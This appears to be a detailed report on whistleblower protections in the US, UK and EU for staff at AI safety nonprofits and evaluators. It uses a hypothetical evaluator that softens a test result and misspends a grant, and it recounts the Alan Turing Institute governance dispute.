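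Employees who complain of discrimination or harassment have separate protections, some of which depend on the employer's size. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute, covers employers with 15 or more employees, so people in a very small research group have to rely on state law.

### Could Sarbanes-Oxley protect an evaluator's staff?

The better-known whistleblower clause of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1514A of title 18, applies to companies with registered securities and to the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It protects employees who report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. A nonprofit has no shares to register, but the clause also forbids retaliation by any "contractor" or "subcontractor" of a covered company, and a nonprofit that does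 evaluations for such a company may be one.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whom the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects from retaliation by a public company's contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees. The firms argued that the Act only stopped contractors from retaliating against the public company's employees, which would have protected nobody in this case. The Court held, six to three, that the Act also protects a contractor's own employees. The majority noted that outside accountants and lawyers had seen the fraud at Enron, and that Congress had wanted such people to be able to speak. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that this reading might let a babysitter sue a parent who happened to work for a listed retailer.

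An evaluator who tests a listed company's model is much like an outside accountant, since both check a client's claims for other people's benefit. METR has worked with Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, is listed. It is less clear that METR is a contractor, because it receives only access from AI companies and takes no fee. Apollo Research, which generally asks for a market price, would more easily count as one.

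The harder condition to meet is fraud. Neither understating a dangerous result nor ignoring a danger is fraud in itself. Understating a result comes closer to fraud if the company then tells investors that independent testers found its model safe, and the evaluator's director knew the wording was for that purpose. The majority in *Lawson* did not settle how far the clause extends, and lower courts have since set limits. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania refused protection to a contractor's employee who had reported his own firm for overcharging Merck, a listed drug company, because the fraud he reported was against the public company, not by it. The softened result is closer to *Lawson* than to *Gibney*, because the client itself would be misleading investors.

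Section 1514A might protect the researcher if the client is listed, the evaluator works under a paid contract, and the false result is part of a scheme to mislead investors. A researcher who reports only that a model is dangerous could not rely on the section.

### California, New York and New Jersey

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) calls California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The statute applies equally to nonprofits. It protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The statute also protects employees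 who refuse to take part in something unlawful.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code can protect staff who report wrongdoing by people other than their employer, as a state appeal court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013). This matters for evaluators' staff, because much of what they learn concerns clients. California also presumes, for the purposes of the Labor Code, that anyone who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring organisation can show otherwise, so a fellow on a stipend has a better chance of coverage there than in most other places.

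The weakness of these protections is that they require some law to have been broken. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. In mid-2025, they judged it highly uncertain whether even this was illegal, and doubted that an employee dismissed after telling a government agency would have any remedy.

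The whistleblower protection in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has been in force since January 2026 but covers few nonprofit staff. It applies only to organisations that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An evaluator's staff do not qualify, because their employer trains no such model. The Allen Institute for AI builds models, but it would have to train one far larger than those it has published to be covered. The OpenAI Foundation controls a frontier developer, but that probably does not make the foundation one.

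Employees covered by SB 53 can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They can report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal wording, "substantial and specific" danger, which they consider broader and arguably a better fit for the uncertain risks of frontier AI. This difference matters only for reports of danger. An employee who reports that the developer has ignored its published safety framework does not have to show that anyone could die.

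SB 53 matters to nonprofit staff mainly because it creates new offences for them to report. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An evaluator's employee who reasonably believes that a client is using a softened evaluation report to make such a statement, and who reports it, is reporting a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 should protect that employee, even though SB 53's own clause does not. In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that they create a system for certifying independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors. If the rules made under these laws require evaluators to report results honestly, an evaluator that softened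 its own findings would be breaking state law, and its staff would have another breach to report.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses a practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies to employers with as few as one employee. The employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislatures, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that managers would destroy evidence.

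The phrase "of the employer" is awkward for staff at an evaluator, because a danger that comes from a client's model is not obviously a practice of the organisation that tested it. The researcher would do better to describe the danger as the evaluator's own practice of issuing reports that understate what a model can do. That seems to fit the hypothetical case, though a court would have to accept that a misleading report can itself be a danger to the public.

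Section 715-b of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law also requires larger nonprofits to have a whistleblower policy. That policy must cover breaches of the organisation's own rules, so the researcher would have a second route if the evaluator had a written policy on research integrity.

Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act also goes beyond illegality, protecting employees who object to a practice they reasonably believe conflicts with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. It also protects employees who disclose a breach of law by another employer that has a business relationship with their own. The relationship between an evaluator and its client fits this provision almost exactly, so lawmakers could borrow it to protect evaluators'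 staff.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report certain AI risks even if no law has been broken. Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

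The bill defines an employer as anyone who pays a covered individual for work and is engaged in commerce or in an activity affecting commerce. The employer does not have to make a profit, develop AI or have a minimum number of staff. A nonprofit that pays researchers, rents computing power and signs contracts with AI companies would almost certainly qualify. Commentary often describes the bill more narrowly, as a law for AI companies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives that impression.

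Covered individuals include current and former employees and independent contractors. Unpaid volunteers and trustees would not be covered. Fellows on stipends are a borderline case because the nonprofit pays them but may not employ them or hire them as contractors.

The bill's definition of an AI violation suits evaluators well. It refers to "any failure" to respond to a danger without specifying whose, so the researcher could report the client. The security clause is also useful, because someone could steal an unreleased model from an evaluator that has access to it. Even the misspent grant might count if the money was federal and meant for AI research, because the first part of the definition covers any breach of federal law "related to" the development or use of AI. A court might think this reading stretches the bill's purpose.

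The bill is stricter about who receives a report. It protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the same employer with power to deal with the problem. A report to the client's own hotline or to a funder would not count, because neither is the researcher's employer. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill does not cover disclosures to the media and watchdog groups, and they think this is a sensible way to protect trade secrets from disgruntled employees. They add that, "for better or worse", the bill would probably not cover warnings about highly speculative future harms.

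The bill protects disclosures only to certain recipients. In the dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, two of the dismissed employees said the company told them they lost their jobs for communicating with outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, such contact would not have been a protected disclosure if the bill had been in force. AI staff who confide in a nonprofit evaluator because it understands the technology would take the same risk under the bill as they do now.

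Bullock and Arnold considered the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no later formal step as of June 2026. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the committee considering the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

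Grassley has tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September he tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Grassley's may have been one of them. Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

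Lawmakers had not settled the defence bill by 1 December 2026. Most of the AI debate over it concerned exports of advanced chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If the whistleblower text is not in the final defence bill and does not pass on its own, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Reintroduction is quite likely, since half of the senators who introduced the text were Democrats.

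Other federal proposals could weaken state protection. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, contains whistleblower provisions, but it would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan was later reworking a related bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. It is unclear whether either version would displace SB 53's whistleblower clause, which regulates employment. General statutes such as section 1102.5 look safer because they do not regulate AI.

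### The United Kingdom

Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies to charities and companies of any size. It protects a worker who makes a disclosure that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, or the concealment of any of these. The failure can happen inside or outside the UK.

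Since the 1990s, British law has protected staff who report some dangers that break no law. The worker has to believe that the danger has happened, is happening or "is likely to" happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely", in the clause on legal obligations, as more probable than not. If the same reading applies to danger, a researcher who reports what they believe is a 10% chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster has not made a protected disclosure, however bad the disaster would be. This would be a serious gap, because much of the concern about advanced AI involves unlikely but terrible outcomes. The researcher could avoid it by reporting a concealed breach of a legal obligation instead, if there was one.

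A worker can always report to the employer. If the failure is mainly someone else's, the worker can also report to that person or organisation, so a London evaluator's staff can take a concern about a model directly to the company that built it. None of the American laws described above clearly allows for this. Workers can also report to regulators that the government has named for particular subjects, such as the Charity Commission for the administration of charities. Reports to the press or a funder can qualify for protection under stricter conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain, and the report must be reasonable. Usually the worker must also have already reported to the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence.

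In 2025, employees of the Alan Turing Institute complained to the Charity Commission, which the Act recognises as a recipient of whistleblowing reports. Whether a particular complaint qualified for protection would depend on its content. A report that trustees had neglected their legal duties would qualify much more easily than one about an unpleasant working atmosphere. The Court of Appeal held in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017) that a complaint about the worker's own treatment can still be in the public interest, depending partly on how many other people the issue affects.

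Trustees and volunteers have weaker protection because the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers". In 2019 the Supreme Court read the Act to include Claire Gilham, a district judge who held an office and had no contract of employment, because excluding her violated her right to free expression without discrimination. Nigel MacLennan's case against the British Psychological Society tested whether human rights law could extend the term further. In 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent his case back for the tribunal to reconsider in light of Gilham's, which led to a ruling against him in February 2026.

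A trustee of an AI charity who takes evidence of financial abuse to the regulator can lose the post and have no claim under Part IVA, unless his appeal succeeds. An unpaid research volunteer probably has no claim either. External job applicants are also unprotected, except in the health service, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). A British charity could therefore reject a researcher for having reported a previous employer without breaking this law.

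### The European Union

EU Directive 2019/1937, which member states had to write into national law, has the widest definition of a whistleblower. It includes employees, self-employed people, volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and members of governing bodies, even non-executive ones. Former staff and job applicants are also covered. A volunteer trustee like MacLennan would qualify both as a volunteer and as a member of a governing body, but the UK left the EU before the deadline for applying the directive.

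The directive is also the best fit for people who learn about danger at a client. It covers information about breaches in the organisation where the reporter works "or in another organisation" with which the reporter has had contact through work. Reporters can choose between an internal channel and a public authority. They can go public if earlier reports produced no proper action, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or be ineffective.

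Organisations with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. This threshold applies only to the duty to have a channel, so staff of a 30-person evaluator are still protected from retaliation. But if the evaluator has no official internal channel, it is less certain that telling a manager counts as an internal report. In that case, reporting to the public authority is probably safer.

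The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, which include public procurement, product safety, consumer protection, data protection and the EU's own budget. A report of danger alone does not qualify. Since 2 August 2026, article 87 of the 2024 AI Act has extended the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores a dangerous test result may therefore be breaking EU law, even though it would break no law in most American states. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a warning about an unreleased model may come too early for protection.

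Member states can go further than the directive. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since July 2023, also covers reports of any criminal offence and of some lesser breaches that threaten life, health or the rights of employees. Its main public reporting office is at the Federal Office of Justice.

### The invented evaluator in four places

The table sets out the laws side by side. S. 1792 is a bill and has no legal force.

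| Law | Who it protects | Subjects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Anyone | Federal offences; the information must be true | Federal law enforcement |
| US: 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Misuse of federal awards; substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, grant officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible managers |
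| US: False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h) | Employees, contractors, agents | False claims for federal money | None specified |
| US: 26 U.S.C. 7623(d) | Employees | Breaches of tax law | IRS, Treasury, Justice Department, Congress, supervisors |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 1514A | Employees of listed companies and, after *Lawson*, of their contractors | Fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
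| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of statute or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
| California SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier developers | Breaches of SB 53; catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Illegal or dangerous practices of the employer | Supervisors, public bodies |
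| New York Not-for-Profit Corporation Law 715-b | Directors, officers, employees and volunteers of larger nonprofits | Illegality; breaches of the nonprofit's own policies | Whoever the required policy names |
| New Jersey Conscientious Employee Protection Act | Employees | Illegality, including by a business partner; for objections, also conflict with public policy on safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
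| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law; substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors |
| UK: Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA | Workers | Crime, breach of legal obligation, danger, concealment and others | Employer, person responsible, named regulators; others on stricter conditions |
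| EU: Directive 2019/1937 | Workers, volunteers, trainees, board members and others | Breaches of listed EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channel, public authority; the public in some cases |

Suppose that the 30-person evaluator had its office in each of four cities in turn, and that the researcher is an employee.

A report about the misspent grant is easier to protect in every city except perhaps Berlin. In San Francisco, if the money was federal, the researcher could rely on section 4712 and section 1102.5, and on the False Claims Act if the evaluator had lied to obtain payment. If the money came from the private foundation, section 4712 and the False Claims Act would not apply. Section 1102.5 should still apply, because California law requires an organisation that accepts a charitable contribution to spend it on the stated purpose. A New York statute likewise requires a nonprofit's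 board to use gifts for the purposes the donor specified, so section 740 covers the report. The researcher would normally have to raise the problem inside the organisation before writing to the attorney general.

In London, breaking a grant agreement is a breach of a legal obligation, and a charity's misuse of its funds is plausibly a matter of public interest. The researcher could tell the trustees or the Charity Commission. Protection is least certain in Berlin if the money was private. German whistleblower law covers a transfer that amounts to criminal breach of trust or involves EU funds, but it probably does not cover a breach of contract with a foundation. The researcher would not have clear protection in any of the four cities for writing to the foundation first, although British law could allow it under the stricter conditions.

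The cities compare differently on the softened test result, and New York is more promising for the researcher. In San Francisco, the researcher has to connect the result to a broken law, most likely SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban applies only if the client is a frontier developer, it used the result publicly, and the danger was on a catastrophic scale. A result showing that a model helps with ordinary fraud would not be enough. Otherwise the researcher depends on the literal reading of section 4712, which would help only because the evaluator happens to hold a federal grant for something else. New York's section 740 covers danger even when no law is broken, provided a court sees the softened report as the evaluator's own dangerous practice.

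In London, the researcher could report a likely danger to health or safety, or the concealment of a breach, to the AI company as well as to the evaluator's trustees. The main risk is that a tribunal would find the harm possible but not likely.

Berlin may offer the strongest protection for reporting the test result, although it offers the weakest for reporting on the foundation's grant. If the client sells its model in the EU and the result points to a systemic risk that the client left unaddressed, the researcher would be reporting a suspected breach of the AI Act at an organisation they dealt with through work. The evaluator is too small to be required to have an internal reporting channel, so the report should probably go to the public authority. If the client has not yet released the model, the Act may not apply, in which case the researcher would be better protected in New York or London.

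## Reporting to regulators and other outside bodies

A researcher in Berlin who decides to report the softened test result to a public authority must choose which one. The reporting office at Germany's Federal Office of Justice accepts many kinds of report. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies offering general-purpose models, has had an online reporting tool since November 2025. In San Francisco or New York, the researcher could choose between the IRS, the state attorney general and, depending on who paid for the work, an inspector general. In London, the researcher could go to the Charity Commission. These bodies investigate organisations and do not represent the person who made the report. Of the bodies described here, only the US federal agency that awarded a grant can order an employer to reinstate a dismissed employee.

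### The EU AI Office

People can use the AI Office's tool anonymously, write in any official EU language and attach files in any format. They get a private inbox where officials can post questions and progress updates. An anonymous letter would not allow that exchange, and the researcher would probably need it, because an official who has never seen the evaluator's test logs could easily miss what the client had asked the evaluator to soften. Under the EU directive on whistleblowers, national authorities such as the German office must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the reporter what they have done about it within three months, or six if the case justifies the delay.

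If officials find a report credible, they can use enforcement powers that the AI Office has had since August 2026. They can demand documents from the developer, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, require the company to reduce a risk, and as a last resort restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company that answers an official request with misleading information, which could include a client that presented the softened report as the full result.

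The AI Office has no such powers over the evaluator, because the evaluator offers no model of its own, so the misspent grant is outside the office's remit. The office also cannot undo retaliation, so a researcher who lost a job after using the tool would have to go to a German labour court. The tool is only about a year old, so there is not yet a series of annual figures showing how often reports lead to action.

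California has a narrower channel under SB 53, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents. An evaluator's staff can therefore use it, although SB 53's employment protection does not cover them. But most of what evaluators find would not qualify, because the definition of an incident covers events such as a death after a developer loses control of a model and excludes deceptive behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

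### The IRS and state attorneys general

Anyone can report a nonprofit to the IRS on Form 13909, a short complaint form. It has boxes for common problems, including political campaigning, deceptive fundraising and officers using the organisation's assets for personal gain, and a space for anything else. The person reporting can attach evidence and either leave out their name or give it and tick a box saying they fear retaliation. Specialist staff then decide whether to open an examination, send the organisation questions or close the matter.

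The IRS sends an acknowledgement letter to anyone who files a complaint and gives an address, but they usually hear nothing more. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential, and the IRS will not confirm that it is examining an organisation. If the organisation loses its tax exemption, the person who complained learns of it from the public notice. Few complaints are likely to lead to that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS examined 0.71% of charitable organisations in 2013. A well-documented complaint presumably makes an examination more likely, but people outside the IRS cannot tell by how much.

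The IRS tells people a little more if they use Form 211, the claim form for a financial award. Since a 2019 reform, it has had to notify them when it sends their case for audit and when the taxpayer pays. In large cases, it pays them between 15% and 30% of what it collects. Claimants must have information about unpaid tax and must sign under penalty of perjury, so they cannot be anonymous.

Neither form would help much at the invented evaluator. Spending one AI safety grant on another AI safety project breaks the donor's terms, but the money still pays for charitable research, which is mainly what tax exemption depends on. The IRS would take more interest if the director had spent the grant on personal benefits, such as a house. It could then charge the director a tax of 25% of the improper benefit, and a further 200% if the director did not put the matter right. It could also revoke the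 organisation's exemption, which would hurt the reporter's colleagues too.

State attorneys general are better placed to deal with a misspent gift, because they enforce the terms on which people give to charity. Larger states have dedicated offices, such as New York's Charities Bureau and California's Registry of Charities and Fundraisers. The reporter sends a complaint form with any supporting documents. Staff check that the state has authority over the organisation and may ask it for records or a response. They can then close the matter, negotiate a settlement, or go to court to recover money, remove directors or dissolve the organisation. The office acts for the public, so it does not give the complainant legal advice, and it generally keeps its investigation confidential. Reporters may want to ask beforehand whether the office might send the complaint to the organisation for comment.

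New York's attorney general has also sued a nonprofit that mistreated whistleblowers, the National Rifle Association, which is chartered in the state. The suit was filed in 2020 and took three and a half years to reach a verdict. In February 2024 a jury found that the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, had cost it $5.4 million, and that the association had broken the state's whistleblower rules for nonprofits. A judge later barred LaPierre from holding office there for ten years. The money went to the association, because the attorney general had sued to protect its assets, and the whistleblowers had to pursue their own claims.

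Few states could bring a case of that size. A 2016 study by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in all the state offices that oversee charities. An attorney general is more likely to act when an organisation is large and well known, and a 30-person evaluator that misdirected a grant could expect much less attention than OpenAI has had. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined academics and others in a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up control of the company. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had talked to both offices. The letter may have had some influence, but the two offices were already examining the plan.

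### Inspectors general

Reports about federal money go to the inspector general of the agency that awarded it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the AI research in American universities, has its own inspector general. Whistleblowers report through a hotline or web form, and staff can then open an investigation, pass the matter to auditors or send it to the officials who manage the grant. Investigators can subpoena records, refer a case to the Justice Department, and recommend that the agency suspend the grant or bar the organisation from future awards. Whistleblowers usually receive a confirmation but hear little else while an inquiry is open.

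The researcher might also use this route to report the softened result if NSF money had paid for the tests. NSF's rules on research misconduct define falsification to include changing or omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate, which fits the invented case better than almost any statute does. However, the NSF expects the organisation that holds the grant to deal with most allegations first, so the report might be sent back to the evaluator. A university would have a research integrity office to handle it, but at the invented evaluator the job might fall to the head of operations, who works for the director.

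Retaliation complaints from staff of federal grantees follow a separate procedure. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the employer to reinstate the person with back pay. This procedure does not cover staff of evaluators funded entirely by private foundations.

Confidence in these offices has also suffered. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the departments of Defense and Energy, which both fund AI research. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

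### The Charity Commission

The Charity Commission's remit extends to money given for charitable purposes, so it would easily cover the misspent grant. It would cover the softened test result only if the trustees neglected their duties in allowing it. Commission staff first assess whether the report is serious and within their remit. They can then open a compliance case, which usually involves questioning the trustees and can end in formal advice or an official warning. In the worst cases the Commission can open a statutory inquiry, which gives it powers to freeze bank accounts and remove trustees. It cannot decide an employment dispute or order a charity to take anyone back, which is a matter for a tribunal.

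In the year to March 2026 the Commission received 594 disclosures and opened 465 compliance cases from whistleblowers' reports, according to Civil Society. A report to the Commission seems much more likely to get a response than a complaint to the IRS, though the comparison is rough because an IRS examination is far more demanding than a compliance case. The Commission gave regulatory advice to the trustees of only 23 charities. Governance was still the most common subject, with 229 disclosures, down from 303 the year before, while disclosures about safeguarding rose from 84 to 138.

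British law requires the Commission to publish these totals every year, but it does not require the Commission to tell individual whistleblowers what became of their reports. Someone who thinks the Commission handled a case badly can complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, normally through an MP.

Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders* reports that in July 2026 a House of Commons committee concluded that the Charity Commission had been in contempt of Parliament. The Commission had tried to stop the ombudsman from putting before the Commons two critical reports on its handling of sexual abuse inquiries at two charities, and had previously denied doing so. Its chair, Julia Unwin, apologised "unreservedly". The Commission also asked a senior judge, Gary Hickinbottom, to review how it had treated two whistleblowers,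 Lara Hall and Damian Murray, with a report due in autumn 2026. The minister responsible for charities expressed "full confidence" in the Commission's leaders, and two whistleblowers asked her to retract the statement. Staff at an AI charity would have reason to read the judge's findings before deciding whether to give the Commission their names.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Staff at the Alan Turing Institute have taken their concerns to its board, and staff or others have also gone to the regulator, the institute's main public funder and the press. Before this, in April 2024, an independent panel that reviewed the institute's first five years found clear value in its work but said its governance structure was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

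At the end of 2024, 93 staff, a little under a quarter of the workforce, signed a letter to the board expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership team. According to press accounts, they also warned that cost cuts were endangering the institute's reputation. The number of signatures made the letter an unusually strong internal report, and signing as a group gives staff some safety. Staff later told the regulator that they had raised their concerns with leaders, including the chair, Doug Gurr, and that "no meaningful action" had followed.

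Someone also sent an anonymous complaint to the funder, UKRI, which did not investigate it. According to Civil Society, UKRI passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team on the grounds that the institute is an independent legal entity. The institute has said that an independent investigation found no concerns. Both statements may be true, since a whistleblowing team can hire an outside investigator. But the complainant went to the funder and got an inquiry arranged by the institute. A funder could avoid this by asking the complainant before forwarding anything, or by choosing the investigator itself.

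The government was also pressing for changes. In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute telling it to put defence first. He also wanted new leaders and said that the government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. The institute could hardly refuse, because its core grant provides about £20m a year, a little under half of its recent income. It had already begun a restructuring that put about 50 jobs at risk. The chief technology officer had left in May after eight months, and two long-standing programme directors, Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, resigned in July.

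In August 2025 staff at the Alan Turing Institute sent the Charity Commission a complaint that set out eight concerns, and sent the BBC a copy. BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reports that they accused the leadership of misusing public funds, failing to deliver the charity's mission and presiding over a "toxic internal culture". They described spending decisions that lacked transparency, measurable results and evidence of trustee oversight, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its grant. They stayed anonymous, citing "a well-founded fear of retaliation".

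The institute replied that it had not received notice of a complaint or seen the letter. In a message to staff, Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging", promised openness and linked to the institute's whistleblowing guidelines. According to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, they did not directly answer the accusations of retaliation. The whistleblowers called the response "performative".

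Some of the complaint was about strategy, over which a regulator has little power. Trustees may choose defence work over health research as long as it serves the charity's purposes. The choice also had critics outside the institute, including Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, who called it "a perversion" of the original mission in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The allegations about spending and oversight were better suited to the Commission. Paul O'Donnell, who runs a workplace relations firm, told Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* that charities need to understand the difference between agitation, grievances and whistleblowing, and this complaint may have contained all three.

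At first the Commission said only that it was assessing the concerns "to determine any regulatory role for us", and stressed that it had not opened a statutory inquiry. By 5 September it had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The institute announced that week that Innes would leave later in the year. She said that her work on a new strategy was concluding and that it was the right time for new leadership. Gurr thanked her for a "major contribution", according to Charity Times' *CEO at governance row hit charity steps down*. The staff and the minister had both asked for new leaders, so her departure cannot be attributed to the complaint alone. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces a written answer of 18 September in which the science minister, Lord Vallance, said that the institute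 had made progress but that "further steps are needed".

In October Gurr told the BBC that a third party, which he did not name, had investigated all the concerns and found "no substance" in them. The institute had said in August that it had not seen the complaint to the Commission, and the Commission's case was still open when he spoke. He may have meant an inquiry held between August and October, or the earlier one into the complaint to UKRI. Without the investigator's name or report, outsiders cannot tell which allegations the inquiry covered.

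Press reports in March 2026 said that the Commission had given the trustees formal advice. This is one of its milder measures, and it suggests that the Commission saw something to improve, but it is not a finding that anyone misused money. UKRI then published its own review, in which it praised the institute's science but found value for money "not yet satisfactory". As UKRI describes it, the review called for stronger and more transparent governance, and for the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that the institute had let them lapse. These conclusions support the staff's broad complaint that oversight was weak. They neither support nor refute the accusations about misused funds and a toxic culture, which UKRI's published summary does not discuss.

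UKRI wanted a plan from the Alan Turing Institute and its incoming chief executive by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment. *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 30 November 2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" and concluded that the institute was on the right trajectory.

The published accounts contain much more about fear of retaliation than about retaliation itself. In October 2025 the original whistleblowers were still working at the institute, and spoke to the BBC anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The press reports name no one who was dismissed or demoted for complaining, and mention no tribunal finding of retaliation. This may be because nobody retaliated, or because managers could not easily identify the whistleblowers among more than 400 staff. The institute also said in August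 2025, during its restructuring, that it would make more people redundant or not renew their contracts, so a whistleblower whose contract ended would have had difficulty showing why. Staff at a 30-person evaluator would have the same difficulty and would be easier to identify.

### Organisations that advise reporters

The Turing staff had to judge for themselves which recipient would act, and several organisations help with that decision. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets people inside AI organisations anonymously ask independent experts whether a concern is well founded, without giving confidential details. The researcher could ask, for instance, whether a particular kind of test result is normally important enough to appear in a summary. AIWI designed the service for people at AI companies, but an evaluator's question would be much the same. The service would be less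 useful for the misspent grant, which calls for an accountant or a lawyer.

Government Accountability Project, founded in 1977 and based in Washington, is a better choice for the grant. Its lawyers represent whistleblowers, help them take evidence to Congress or an agency, and prepare them to deal with journalists. Its clients have come from government, companies and nonprofits, and it is used to disputes about public money. It can take on only some of the people who ask for help, and a dispute over one private grant at a small charity may not be among its priorities.

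Psst, a newer nonprofit focused on technology and government, offers an encrypted online "safe" where people can deposit what they know. It looks for similar deposits so that several people can come forward together with legal support. This works best in a large organisation. Within the invented evaluator, only the four or five people who saw the raw data could corroborate a report of the softened result. But someone at the client company might also know that it had asked for the change, and that person and the evaluator's employee would probably never find each other any other way.

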